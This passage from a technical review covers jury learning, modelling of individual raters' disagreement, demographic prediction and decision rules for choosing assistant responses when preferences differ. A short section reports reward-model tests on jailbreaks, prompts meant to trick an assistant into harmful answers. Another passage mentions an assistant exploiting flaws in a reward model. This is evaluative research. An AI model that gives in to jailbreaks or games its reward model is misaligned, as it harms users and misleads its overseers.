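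Jury learning was not among the 15 algorithms, but the result matters because the main reason to compose a jury is to give dissenters more weight. If the model pulls its predictions for dissenters toward the average rater, giving dissenters more seats will change the verdict less than it would with real people. It is unclear from the study how much of the extra error reflects unusual opinions, because careless raters also disagree with everyone else, and no model can predict random answers.

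Raters' inconsistency probably also accounts for part of the remaining 0.61. *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement* (Gordon, 2023) presents jury learning together with the disagreement deconvolution, which estimates how much of the disagreement among raters is stable, but the error figures above use the raw ratings.

Jury verdicts are harder to test, because no comment had twelve raters. Gordon and colleagues found 550 comments with ten ratings each and treated each comment's ten raters as its jury. They compared the average of the model's ten predictions with the average of the ten actual scores. The mean absolute error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

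Averaging lets errors about different jurors cancel. If the ten errors were independent, an individual error of 0.61 would shrink to about 0.61/√10, or 0.19. The actual error was 0.27, which suggests that the model tends to be wrong about several jurors in the same direction, although the comparison is rough because the two tests used different comments. Drawing 100 juries doesn't remove these shared errors. The researchers say their median protects against mistakes about a few jurors but works less well when the model is wrong about most of them.

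The 550 juries were also made up of whoever happened to rate each comment. The test shows that the model can predict the average score of ten known raters, but not that a jury composed by a moderator would match the verdict of real people with the same traits who rated nothing in the dataset. The full model has no embedding for such people, so it can't include them in a jury.

### What moderators chose

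To find out what juries people would compose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord. The moderators read about an imaginary social network, looked at sample comments, and each allocated twelve jury seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries. They left out two because the moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", while the system treated it as a person who identified as "Other".

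The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the implicit jury, or about nine of the twelve seats instead of three. They also had 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors, a group that made up only about 1% of the dataset's raters. The balance between liberals and conservatives hardly changed. Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness. Ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted, so different samples might have led to different juries.

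On the juries that the moderators composed, the full model predicted individual jurors' judgments with an error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier did worse on these juries than on the whole test set because the moderators had chosen many people whose views it represented badly.

On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. We can't tell how many of these differences were due to the moderators choosing more diverse juries, because the juries' verdicts were also predicted by a different kind of model. A fairer test would run the jury model twice, once with the moderators' compositions and once with the proportions in the dataset.

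The changed verdicts were concentrated on divisive comments. Two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% of the time about the others, which correspond to splits of about 63 to 37 and 75 to 25. Gordon and colleagues conclude that jury learning has the most effect where people are most divided. But divisive comments also tend to have average scores near the threshold, where any two models are more likely to give different verdicts. This result would therefore be likely even if the jury's composition had little influence.

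The study also compared the two systems' decisions only with each other, not with the verdicts of real juries with the same compositions. The moderators didn't apply their juries to a community they run, where members could have complained about the decisions.

### Predicting raters without choosing a jury

Other models predict each rater separately but have no step for choosing jurors. The best-known is in *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021). A shared language model reads the text, and a separate output layer, or head, predicts each rater's label. The system then takes a majority vote over all the heads, so every rater in the dataset has one vote on every item.

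On 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, this system predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. Training a separate model for each rater did worse, at 53.5, because some raters had labelled too few posts. The shared model took about two minutes longer to train than the majority-label model, which took 20.5 minutes.

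The predicted votes were also more divided when the system got the majority label wrong. Their variance, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.170 in those cases and 0.049 when the system got the label right. A moderator could send the divided cases to a person. Finding these cases requires no jury, because it depends only on whether the predicted raters disagree.

Separate heads need many labels per person. On a dataset of emotions with 82 raters, a system with one head per rater beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. With only the 53 raters who had more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, though the two models' results overlapped. Each head has at least 768 weights, and most of Kumar and colleagues' raters gave 20 ratings, which is too few to fit a head for each of them. Jury learning instead represents each rater with an embedding of 32 numbers and uses a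 network that all raters share. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) say the main advantage of embeddings over heads is that they can handle thousands of raters with few labels each.

Newer models have improved on both designs in some tests. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree, trains one model per group, and reports better results than majority labels or individual models. The network in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) has specialised parts for different demographic groups. It predicted safety ratings significantly better than jury learning and did about as well on politeness and toxicity, in roughly half the training time. Jury learning doesn't depend on the 2022 architecture, because a developer could fill the jury's seats using any model that predicts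 individual raters' judgments.

### From comments to an assistant's responses

None of Gordon and colleagues' experiments involved an AI assistant. The researchers name medical decisions and poster design as possible uses of jury learning. In Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), Mitchell Gordon suggests that someone making a poster could choose jurors with particular design experience. Choosing the length or tone of an assistant's answer would be a similar matter of taste, but the researchers didn't test any of these uses.

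Applying jury learning to an assistant would take a small technical change. The model would read a request and a response instead of a comment, and the jury's average rating would serve as the response's score. The developer would need ratings from many identifiable people, which are scarce for assistant responses.

However, the accuracy figures may not carry over to choosing between an assistant's responses. A toxicity verdict compares the jury's average score with a fixed threshold, so a juror's general strictness or leniency can affect it. When the same twelve jurors score two responses, a juror who gives everything one point more raises both averages by the same amount, and the choice stays the same. Any part of the improvement from 0.81 to 0.61 that comes from learning each rater's strictness would therefore not help. The model would have to predict which jurors prefer the detailed answer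 to the concise one, and by how much.

A later project, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), does use simulated people to choose among responses. The jurors belong to cohorts from three centuries, each with its own mixture of moral values. For each jury composition, the project draws 200 random juries of 30 and applies several voting rules, including the Borda count. On a question about gender equality, juries drawn from one of the cohorts picked the same response in all 200 draws under every rule listed. When juries mixed all three cohorts, the rules agreed in only one of three cases, so the winner depended more on how the developer counted the votes. In other recent work, such as *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a "jury" is a panel of language models that grades responses and does not represent human raters.

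## Do jurors chosen by group represent the people they stand for?

A moderator who gives women six of twelve jury seats presumably wants women's views to count for half of the verdict. The main objection to choosing jurors this way is that people's demographic groups may predict their judgments poorly. If two women disagree about as often as a woman and a man do, reserving a seat for a woman doesn't guarantee that any particular view is represented.

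### Group averages and the ecological fallacy

Some groups differ on average in how offensive they find the same comments. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset whose raters match the US population by sex, age and race. In one part, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). After allowing for other traits, Black raters scored comments 0.29 points higher than White raters, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Scores didn't differ significantly between men and women or between education levels.

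These averages reveal little about any one person. Treating a fact about a group's average as a fact about its members is called the ecological fallacy. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.29 means that a random Black rater would score a comment higher than a random White rater only 58% of the time.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much of raters' disagreement about the same item a single demographic trait explains. No trait explained more than 2.6% in POPQUORN, 6.2% in D3CODE, a dataset with raters from different cultures, or 1.7% in DICES, whose raters judged the safety of conversations with AI chatbots. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

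Other studies report shares of all the variation in ratings, including differences between items, so their figures aren't comparable. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of how people judge AI harms, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. According to *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), 92% of the variation in labels for sexism came from differences between tweets, leaving 8% for raters' demographics and everything else.

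### Does a profile help predict a person?

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, which jury learning also uses. Their baseline had a separate output layer for each rater. They then added a layer for each group, shared by all its members, and grouped raters by one trait at a time (gender, age, education or sexual orientation). As a control, they shuffled raters between groups so that the groups no longer matched real traits.

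The real groups gave no significant improvement over the baseline or the shuffled groups. For women's ratings, for example, the F1 scores were 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. However, the experiment only tested whether groups help when the model already has some of a person's own ratings, not when those ratings are missing.

Gordon and colleagues added group information to their model first and individual identity second, and each reduced the error. But Orlikowski and colleagues point out that the baseline in that test predicted aggregated labels, not individual ones. Part of the improvement from adding groups may therefore come from training on individual ratings rather than from knowing raters' groups.

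In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) separated these effects more clearly. They combined five datasets, including parts of POPQUORN and DICES, for a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict a person's rating from the text alone, from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and a number identifying the person.

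When the test contained new texts but familiar raters, the four traits helped a little and the identity number helped much more. Adding the traits to the identity number didn't help further. When the raters were new, none of these additions worked noticeably better than using the text alone.

The researchers then found that the gains from using traits were largest for people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, with no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model had apparently used the unusual combinations to identify individuals, so it had learned about those people rather than their groups. Gordon and colleagues' groups-only model could have benefited in the same way, because it also combined many traits and its test included raters from the training data.

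Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They argue that the 2023 experiment looked at traits one at a time and trained each rater's output layer on too little data. Their model combines education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality and other traits. During training, it moves the profiles of people who gave a text the same label closer together and pushes the others apart. The table compares its F1 scores for predicting individual labels with those of a text-only model, for three ways of turning text into numbers.

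| Text encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with traits | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin emphasise the Sentence-BERT results, but the gain is much smaller with the other two encoders. The text-only model also learned from majority labels, so the comparison has the same weakness as Gordon and colleagues'. Zhang and Çöltekin split the data by text, not by rater, and 2,315 of the 2,316 people in the hate speech data appear in the training set, so the model could again have identified individuals from their profiles. One team in the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe also reported gains from traits, especially nationality and ethnicity. But for the irony data at least, every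 rater in the test set had also appeared in training.

### Predicting a group instead of a person

A jury doesn't need to predict each person well if the errors cancel in the average. Wang and colleagues offer this as a reason for the mixed findings. They divide a judgment into a baseline for the item, a shift due to the person's demographics, and a personal remainder that demographics can't explain. If the remainders are independent and have variance σ², the expected squared error for the average of n people is

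(error in the predicted average)² + σ²/n

with the first term averaged over items. Suppose σ² is 0.20 and demographic information cuts the first term from 0.02 to 0.01. For one person, the total falls from 0.22 to 0.21, which is hard to notice. For twelve people, it falls from 0.037 to 0.027, a reduction of 27%.

Their experiments fit this pattern. Among the language models they trained, adding demographic profiles and reasoning about them lowered accuracy in predicting individuals from 58.3% to 56.5%, averaged over the two possible answers. But it also lowered the squared error of predictions, from 0.198 to 0.181 for groups and from 0.120 to 0.075 for everyone who rated an item.

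The largest gain was for the whole pool of raters, which is odd because differences between groups should matter least there. A model without profiles gets the same input for every rater, so its yes-or-no predictions for an item probably vary little and their average stays near 0 or 1. Even meaningless profiles would make the predictions vary more, which could reduce the squared error. Shuffling the profiles, as the 2023 experiment did with groups, would be a good way to test this.

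### What a seat can still do

Jury learning fills each seat with a model of a particular person, so it doesn't give every woman the average woman's opinion. If women disagree, different draws of the jury will contain different opinions, and the interface shows the spread.

This answers the charge of stereotyping, but it doesn't make assigning seats by group more influential. Given the gap Pei and Jurgens found, moving six of twelve seats from White to Black raters would raise the average score by only about 0.14 on a five-point scale. That could reverse a verdict near the threshold, but most verdicts would stay the same.

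The choice of groups probably matters more when the content is about those groups. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that LGBTQ people find homophobic comments more toxic than other people do, and they expect group information to help more in such cases. So the argument for reserving seats for LGBTQ+ people on a forum's jury is better than the argument for using gender to decide how long an assistant's answers should be.

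Small groups can also have too few raters to represent them. The 2023 sample had only 23 non-binary raters among 5,002. A jury can draw those 23 people repeatedly, but that doesn't show what other non-binary people think.

### Grouping people by how they judge

If demographic groups are a poor guide to people's judgments, a developer can group raters by the judgments themselves. *Beyond Majority Voting* does this with agreement-based clustering, which needs only anonymous rater numbers:

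1. For every pair of raters, find the items that both have labelled.
2. Measure how often they agree beyond what chance would produce, for example with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.
3. Subtract this score from 1 to get a distance, and use a standard clustering algorithm to put raters who are close together into the same cluster.
4. Take the majority label within each cluster, and ask another rater to break ties.
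5. Train a model to predict each cluster's label, then take a majority vote of the clusters.

The researchers used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They report clustered results for 15 of these. In most of the others, the same few people had labelled every item, so each rater counted as a separate cluster.

The best clustered model beat the best model of individual raters on 13 of the 15 datasets and beat a model trained on majority labels on all 15. Some of the largest gains over majority labels are misleading, though, because the majority-label model had probably failed to learn the task. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, the F1 score rose from 23.5 with majority labels to 71.8 with clusters, but a model that always answered "negative" would score about 24. For Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label model scored 26.5, exactly what a model would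 get by always answering "neutral".

The test also doesn't measure whether minority views survive, because the correct answer was always the majority label. Clustering can itself remove minority views, since step 4 takes a majority vote within each cluster. Each cluster then gets one vote, whatever its size. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, the three clusters had three, three and five raters. If ten raters formed clusters of two, two and six, the four people in the smaller clusters could outvote the other six. The number of clusters was based on the smallest number of labels per item, not on how many distinct viewpoints the raters held.

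Clusters of this kind also have no name that their members would recognise. A Black woman can see how many seats on a published jury went to Black women and object, but nobody knows that they belong to cluster 2, so they can't object that it has too few seats or ask one of its members to speak for them. A developer can't recruit more people for the cluster without first having them label items, and adding new data may change who belongs to it.

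For an assistant's style, a developer could restore some of this by describing a cluster by what its members prefer, such as "people who want detailed answers", which users can apply to themselves. But the description has to be accurate, and if the members share several tastes, someone must decide which one to name.

### Juries that choose an assistant's responses

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Rachel Freedman proposes a three-stage method in which a jury of modelled people chooses an assistant's responses, and the jury changes as values change.

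The first stage builds a personal reward model for each rater. All raters share a small set of reward functions, v₁ to v_K, and each rater n has only a set of weights:

R_n(y) = w_n1 × v₁(y) + … + w_nK × v_K(y)

Suppose the two shared functions measure brevity and friendliness. A concise answer scores 1 and 0 on them, and a detailed one scores −1 and 1. Ann, with weights of 1 and 0.5, gives the concise answer 1 and the detailed one −0.5. Ben, with weights of −1 and 0.5, gives them −1 and 1.5. The developer uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn the shared functions and the weights together from comparisons by identified raters. After that, the developer needs to estimate only a few weights for each new person. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough.

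In the second stage, which Freedman calls democratic filtering, the assistant writes several different responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes. Unlike the Borda count, this rule isn't affected by near-copies of a response.

The third stage updates the jury. The developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions and estimates their weights without changing the shared functions. Recent jurors replace older ones. Freedman proves that the distance between the jury's values and the current population's is at most the sum of three errors: the error in estimating jurors' weights, the error from sampling only some people, and

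(ω − 1) × δ/2

where ω is the number of recent rounds that supply jurors and δ is the most that values can shift between rounds. If δ is 0.1, a jury from the last five rounds adds up to 0.2, while a jury from the last two adds up to 0.05 but has fewer members, which increases the sampling error.

The guarantee covers only values that the shared functions can express. If people start to dislike emojis and no shared function responds to emojis, new weights can't capture the change. Freedman also suggests that a diverse jury makes it harder for an assistant to exploit a flaw in one juror's reward model. But jurors share the same functions, so a flaw in one function affects every juror who gives it weight.

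The tests used simulated raters. Freedman fixed the shared functions in advance as six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, and specified by hand how much people in the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries would value each. A language model wrote the candidate answers. From the simulated raters' comparisons, the method recovered weights that ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. This shows that the second step, finding the weights, works when the shared functions are already right, but it doesn't test whether a developer could learn those functions from real people.

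The voting rule mattered a lot for mixed juries, as the question about gender equality shows. Mixed juries usually chose the sixteenth-century jurors' favourite under instant runoff and the twentieth-century jurors' favourite under the Borda count. The sixteenth-century jurors agreed strongly with each other, so they concentrated their first places on one response, which helped it under instant runoff. The Borda count scores whole rankings, and the twentieth-century jurors' favourite placed higher on average across them.

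In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related way of modelling individuals with 530 people who had rated assistants' responses for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of an assistant without knowing which was which. One version used a learned representation of that person, built from shared components, and another was trained on everyone's preferences together. People preferred these two versions to the other two, a generic model and a model given a description of the user in its prompt. But the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one.

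Descriptions with only demographic facts worked about as well as those that also summarised the person's past preferences. The small advantage of personal training could mean that tastes differ less than expected, that they had changed in two years, or that each person had given too few ratings. None of the four versions used a jury, so the experiment did not test whether modelled jurors would choose well for a group.

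### Juries, panels and role-play

A jury of modelled people is trained on data from the people it is meant to represent, unlike panels of language models (also called juries) and language models prompted to play a member of a demographic group.

| Method | What a seat contains | Source of its judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Jury of modelled people | A model of a real rater | Ratings by that person and by similar people |
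| Panel of language models | A language model | The model's own training |
| Demographic role-play | An imagined member of a group | What the language model has learned about the group |

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested role-play with 23 openly available language models. The models rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on five-point scales, with and without an instruction to judge as, for example, a Black woman. The researchers compared the models' probabilities for each rating with the ratings given by real people from that group. Their similarity score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions at opposite ends of the scale.

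When given no profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best. Models from five developers showed this tendency, so a panel of different language models could easily share it.

Giving a profile to models trained to follow instructions had almost no effect on average, because it made them more similar to real raters in some cases and less similar in others. When these models rated offensiveness, telling them to judge as a Black person reduced their similarity to real Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving an extra 30% of the probability one step away on the scale. Similarity fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, and by 0.087 for Black women.

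The models exaggerated some differences between groups and produced others that were nearly absent among the raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters rated the offensiveness of comments 0.052 above the overall average, but the Black profile raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet the female profile raised the scores by 0.039. Models without instruction training did better with profiles for every gender, race and education group, although the average gain was small.

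The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do better. But in the study, larger models benefited no more from profiles than smaller ones. The human comparison is also noisy, because each text had only about six ratings in total.

Kirk and colleagues tested role-play with more information, giving GPT-4o the PRISM profile of each of their 530 participants and having it repeat the whole experiment as that person. The simulated users ranked the four assistants in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual choices much less accurately than is possible given how consistent people's own choices are. They were also more alike than real users and more influenced by where a response appeared on the screen. Role-play may therefore help a developer compare assistants overall, but it is a poor substitute for a minority's own ratings.

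### Who answers for the jury?

Someone has to decide who sits on a jury, even when its members are modelled accurately. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition, but this isn't enough, because the organisation also chooses the pool of raters, the candidate responses and the voting rule.

Publishing a jury's makeup can conflict with raters' privacy. Occhipinti and colleagues sorted people into two genders, eight age bands, three racial groups and three levels of education, which gives 144 combinations. Their offensiveness data had 251 raters, fewer than two per combination on average, so a detailed description of one seat could identify a person. Jury learning's data include more sensitive traits, such as political affiliation. An organisation can reduce the risk by publishing totals for broad groups, but outsiders then learn less about who is on the jury.

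Raters should also know what they are agreeing to. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that its participants gave informed consent, and Kirk and colleagues asked for consent again before linking participants' new answers to their old ones. Someone who agrees to rate some comments may not have agreed to become a permanent juror whose predicted votes decide other cases. If a rater later withdraws, the developer can delete that person's weights or embedding, but that person's ratings will still have shaped the parts of the model that all raters share.

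An organisation could also use the jury to avoid responsibility by saying that a representative group chose a response, even though none of the jurors saw it and the organisation set every rule. Freedman warns that "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes". One safeguard is to show a sample of the jury's decisions to real members of the groups it is meant to represent, including people who supplied no training data, and publish how often these people agree with them.

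## Which response should an assistant give when preferences are divided?

A soft label, a predicted spread of scores and a simulated jury all describe how people would judge a response. The developer still needs a decision rule to choose which response the assistant should give, and two rules can lead to different choices even when applied to the same perfectly accurate prediction.

Suppose five raters score three answers to the request for sleep advice on a scale of 1 to 5. X is concise, Y is bland and of medium length, and Z is detailed.

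| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, concise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Y, bland | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Z, detailed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.6 |

The next table shows what each side gets, on average, under the main rules.

| Rule | What the assistant gives | The three who prefer X | The two who prefer Z | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
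| Highest average | X | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Low quantile | Y | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Worst-off group | Y, or X and Z half the time each | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Matching the population | X 60% of the time, Z 40% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.08 |
| Steering, showing both, or asking | Each user's favourite | 5, less any cost in time | 5, less any cost in time | 5, less any cost in time |

### The highest average

X has the highest average. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would also rank X first, because X wins 60% of the votes against each rival. But the two raters who want detail give X a 1.

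This rule treats a point as worth the same whoever gains or loses it. For a matter like length, that is often good enough. No other single response gives the five raters a higher total, and the developer doesn't need to know anything about the user. Someone who finds the answer too short can ask for more, so a score of 1 may mean only a few seconds of irritation. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that an assistant may guess what the user wants when little is at stake. The case for the rule is weaker if the same people always get the low scores, or if a low score means something worse than irritation.

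An average also doesn't show how many people find a response acceptable. If the threshold for acceptance is 3, all five raters accept Y and only three accept X, but if it is 4, nobody accepts Y. Asking raters which responses are acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did, avoids having to guess the threshold.

### Avoiding low scores

A risk-averse rule ranks responses by a low quantile of their predicted scores, such as the 10th percentile. This is 1 for X and Z and 3 for Y, so Y ranks first. Any quantile below 40% gives the same result, because two of the five raters gave X a 1. Ranking by the median would put X first.

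Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this rule on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. They trained reward models on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness votes described earlier. For each jailbreak, they checked whether a model scored a harmful response above a safe one. On ordinary prompts, they measured how often the models picked the response that raters had found more helpful.

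| Reward model | How it ranks responses | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance | Average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Switching the categorical model from the average to the 1% quantile reduced how often it preferred harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed the same, two points below the standard model's. A standard model trained only on harmlessness votes did better on jailbreaks, at 3.7%, but it picked the more helpful response only 49.5% of the time, about chance. The experiment tested how reward models rank existing responses, not what an assistant trained with them would write.

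Ranking responses by a low quantile of their ratings works here because a successful jailbreak produces a response that is both helpful and harmful. Suppose raters give such a response 9 out of 10 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and give a refusal 3 and 6. The harmful response has the higher average, 5.0 against 4.5, but the refusal ranks higher on a low quantile because its lower score is 3 rather than 1.

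This caution makes sense for safety, where a few low scores may be the only warning of serious harm and a needless refusal usually does less damage. For taste, a low score means only that somebody dislikes the response. Suppose 98% of people give one answer a 5 and 2% give it a 1, while everybody gives another answer a 2. The 1% quantile picks the second answer, although the first averages 4.92. The rule lets a very small minority veto an answer that almost everyone loves, even when that minority also dislikes the alternative.

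Another risk-averse method subtracts a penalty for spread. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the score

μ − σ²/(2β)

for predicted rewards that follow a normal curve, where β is the weight of the KL penalty in training. X has a variance of 3.84, so at β = 0.1 its score falls from 3.4 to −15.8. Y has no variance and keeps its 3. X would win only if β were above 4.8, far beyond the usual range.

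The derivation assumes the model is unsure of the true reward, so the variance penalty should shrink as data accumulate. If the variance comes from differences in taste, a divisive response keeps the penalty however much data is collected. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, which votes alone don't determine. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so it can change which response wins. Ranking by a low quantile avoids this problem because the quantile doubles along with the scores, leaving the order unchanged.

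### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can also choose the response with the highest score from its least satisfied group. X scores 1 with the detail-lovers and Z scores 1 with the others, so the developer would again choose Y.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this idea into a training method. It needs to know which votes came from the same rater, but not who the raters are:

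1. Start with several reward models, one for each group the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each rater to the model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each model on the votes of its raters, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Measure the average reward that the current policy earns from each group's model.
5. Update the policy to raise the lowest of these averages, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 4.

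In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. But a review can easily be both, and neither group cared about the other's concern, so the test didn't involve a real conflict like the one between X and Z.

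The larger test used another language model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 acting as the raters. Chakraborty and colleagues set up three pairs of groups with different preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, picked the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF, group A / group B | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten from A for each from B |
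|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

When group B was a small minority, ordinary training made the answers worse for it than no training. MaxMin-RLHF did much better for group B, but it seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that column, group B gained two to eight points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so these gains are weak evidence.

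The method also has to compare rewards between groups. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off. A developer would first have to make the scores comparable, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves why an average and a worst-case rule come apart. Suppose one policy gives most people Δ more than another does, and gives a share ε of people Δ less. The average then rises by

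(1 − 2ε) × Δ

which is positive whenever ε is below one half. Moving from Y to X gives three raters 2 points more and two raters 2 points less, so the average rises by (1 − 0.8) × 2 = 0.4. The worst score falls by 2. A worst-case rule rejects the move however small ε is. If 99 of 100 people loved X and one hated it, that rule would still pick Y, at a cost of 198 points to the 99 and a gain of 2 to the one. The paper's own method trains against an adversarial distribution of preferences and caps how far it can concentrate on the hardest ones, which allows positions between the two extremes.

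Protecting the worst-off group can favour a mixture of responses over a bland compromise. An assistant that gives X half the time and Z half the time also gives both groups an average of 3. If the raters scored Y at 2.9, the mixture would win. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found a similar effect when choosing among language models instead of responses. As the researchers gave more protection to the worst-served group of voters, the best choice shifted from the overall favourite to a mixture of models with different strengths. On new votes, the worst-served group's win rate rose and the best-served groups' win rates fell slightly.

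### Matching the population

The remaining options keep more than one view available. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* describes three kinds of pluralistic model. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.

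To match the split among the five raters, the assistant would give X 60% of the time and Z 40%. Compared with always giving X, this lowers the average rating from 3.4 to 3.08. The average rises from 1 to 2.6 for the two raters who prefer detail and falls from 5 to 3.4 for the other three. Proportional answers represent each view according to its support, but every user often gets the answer they like less. Over many requests, 48% of answers are mismatched in this way.

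Kim and colleagues approximate these proportions from pairwise votes. They make each response's probability proportional to u, its lowest share of votes against any rival, which caps how many people can rank it first:

π(y) = u(y)/Σu

In the example, u is 0.6 for X and 0.4 for both Y and Z, so the assistant would give X 43% of the time and Y and Z 29% of the time each. Y is included even though nobody ranks it first, because the votes alone don't rule out that 40% of people do. X and Z each get 71% of their proportional share.

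The method also limits what people can gain by lying. If the two people who prefer detail falsely ranked Y last, they could raise Z's probability to at most 40%.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. X beats both rivals, so strict majority rule always chooses X and never Z, even though Z is the favourite of 40%. Kim and colleagues add a setting that allows gradual adjustment between the two. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and compared the recommended films with films chosen at random.

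| Method | Preferred to a random film | Smallest fraction of its fair share that any film got |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximisation | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 60% | 49% |
| Proportional method, set to follow the majority | 78% | 0 |

The trade-off was smaller in one test with a language model. On a dataset of instructions with two styles of answer, the proportional method won 84.0% of comparisons against the original model, compared with 84.8% for DPO. The smallest fraction of a fair share rose from 38% to 50%. But in an artificial test with ten favourite colours, that fraction was only 9% for the proportional method, and its win rate was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. With many options, votes between pairs give less information about first choices.

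Matching overall frequencies also doesn't ensure that anybody gets the right answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of people in one group choose option A and 20% in the other do. A model that reverses these figures matches the whole population exactly but is badly wrong about both groups. The same can happen with the five raters. If the assistant gives Z to two of the people who want X, and X to everyone else, it matches the overall frequencies of 60% X and 40% Z, but only one person is satisfied and the average is 1.8.

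### Steering each user to one view

Giving X to the three people who want it and Z to the other two produces the same frequencies, but everyone gets a 5. Brodkey and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which two equally common types of user want opposite responses. Giving each type its favourite achieves the maximum possible utility, twice the average from any fixed mixture.

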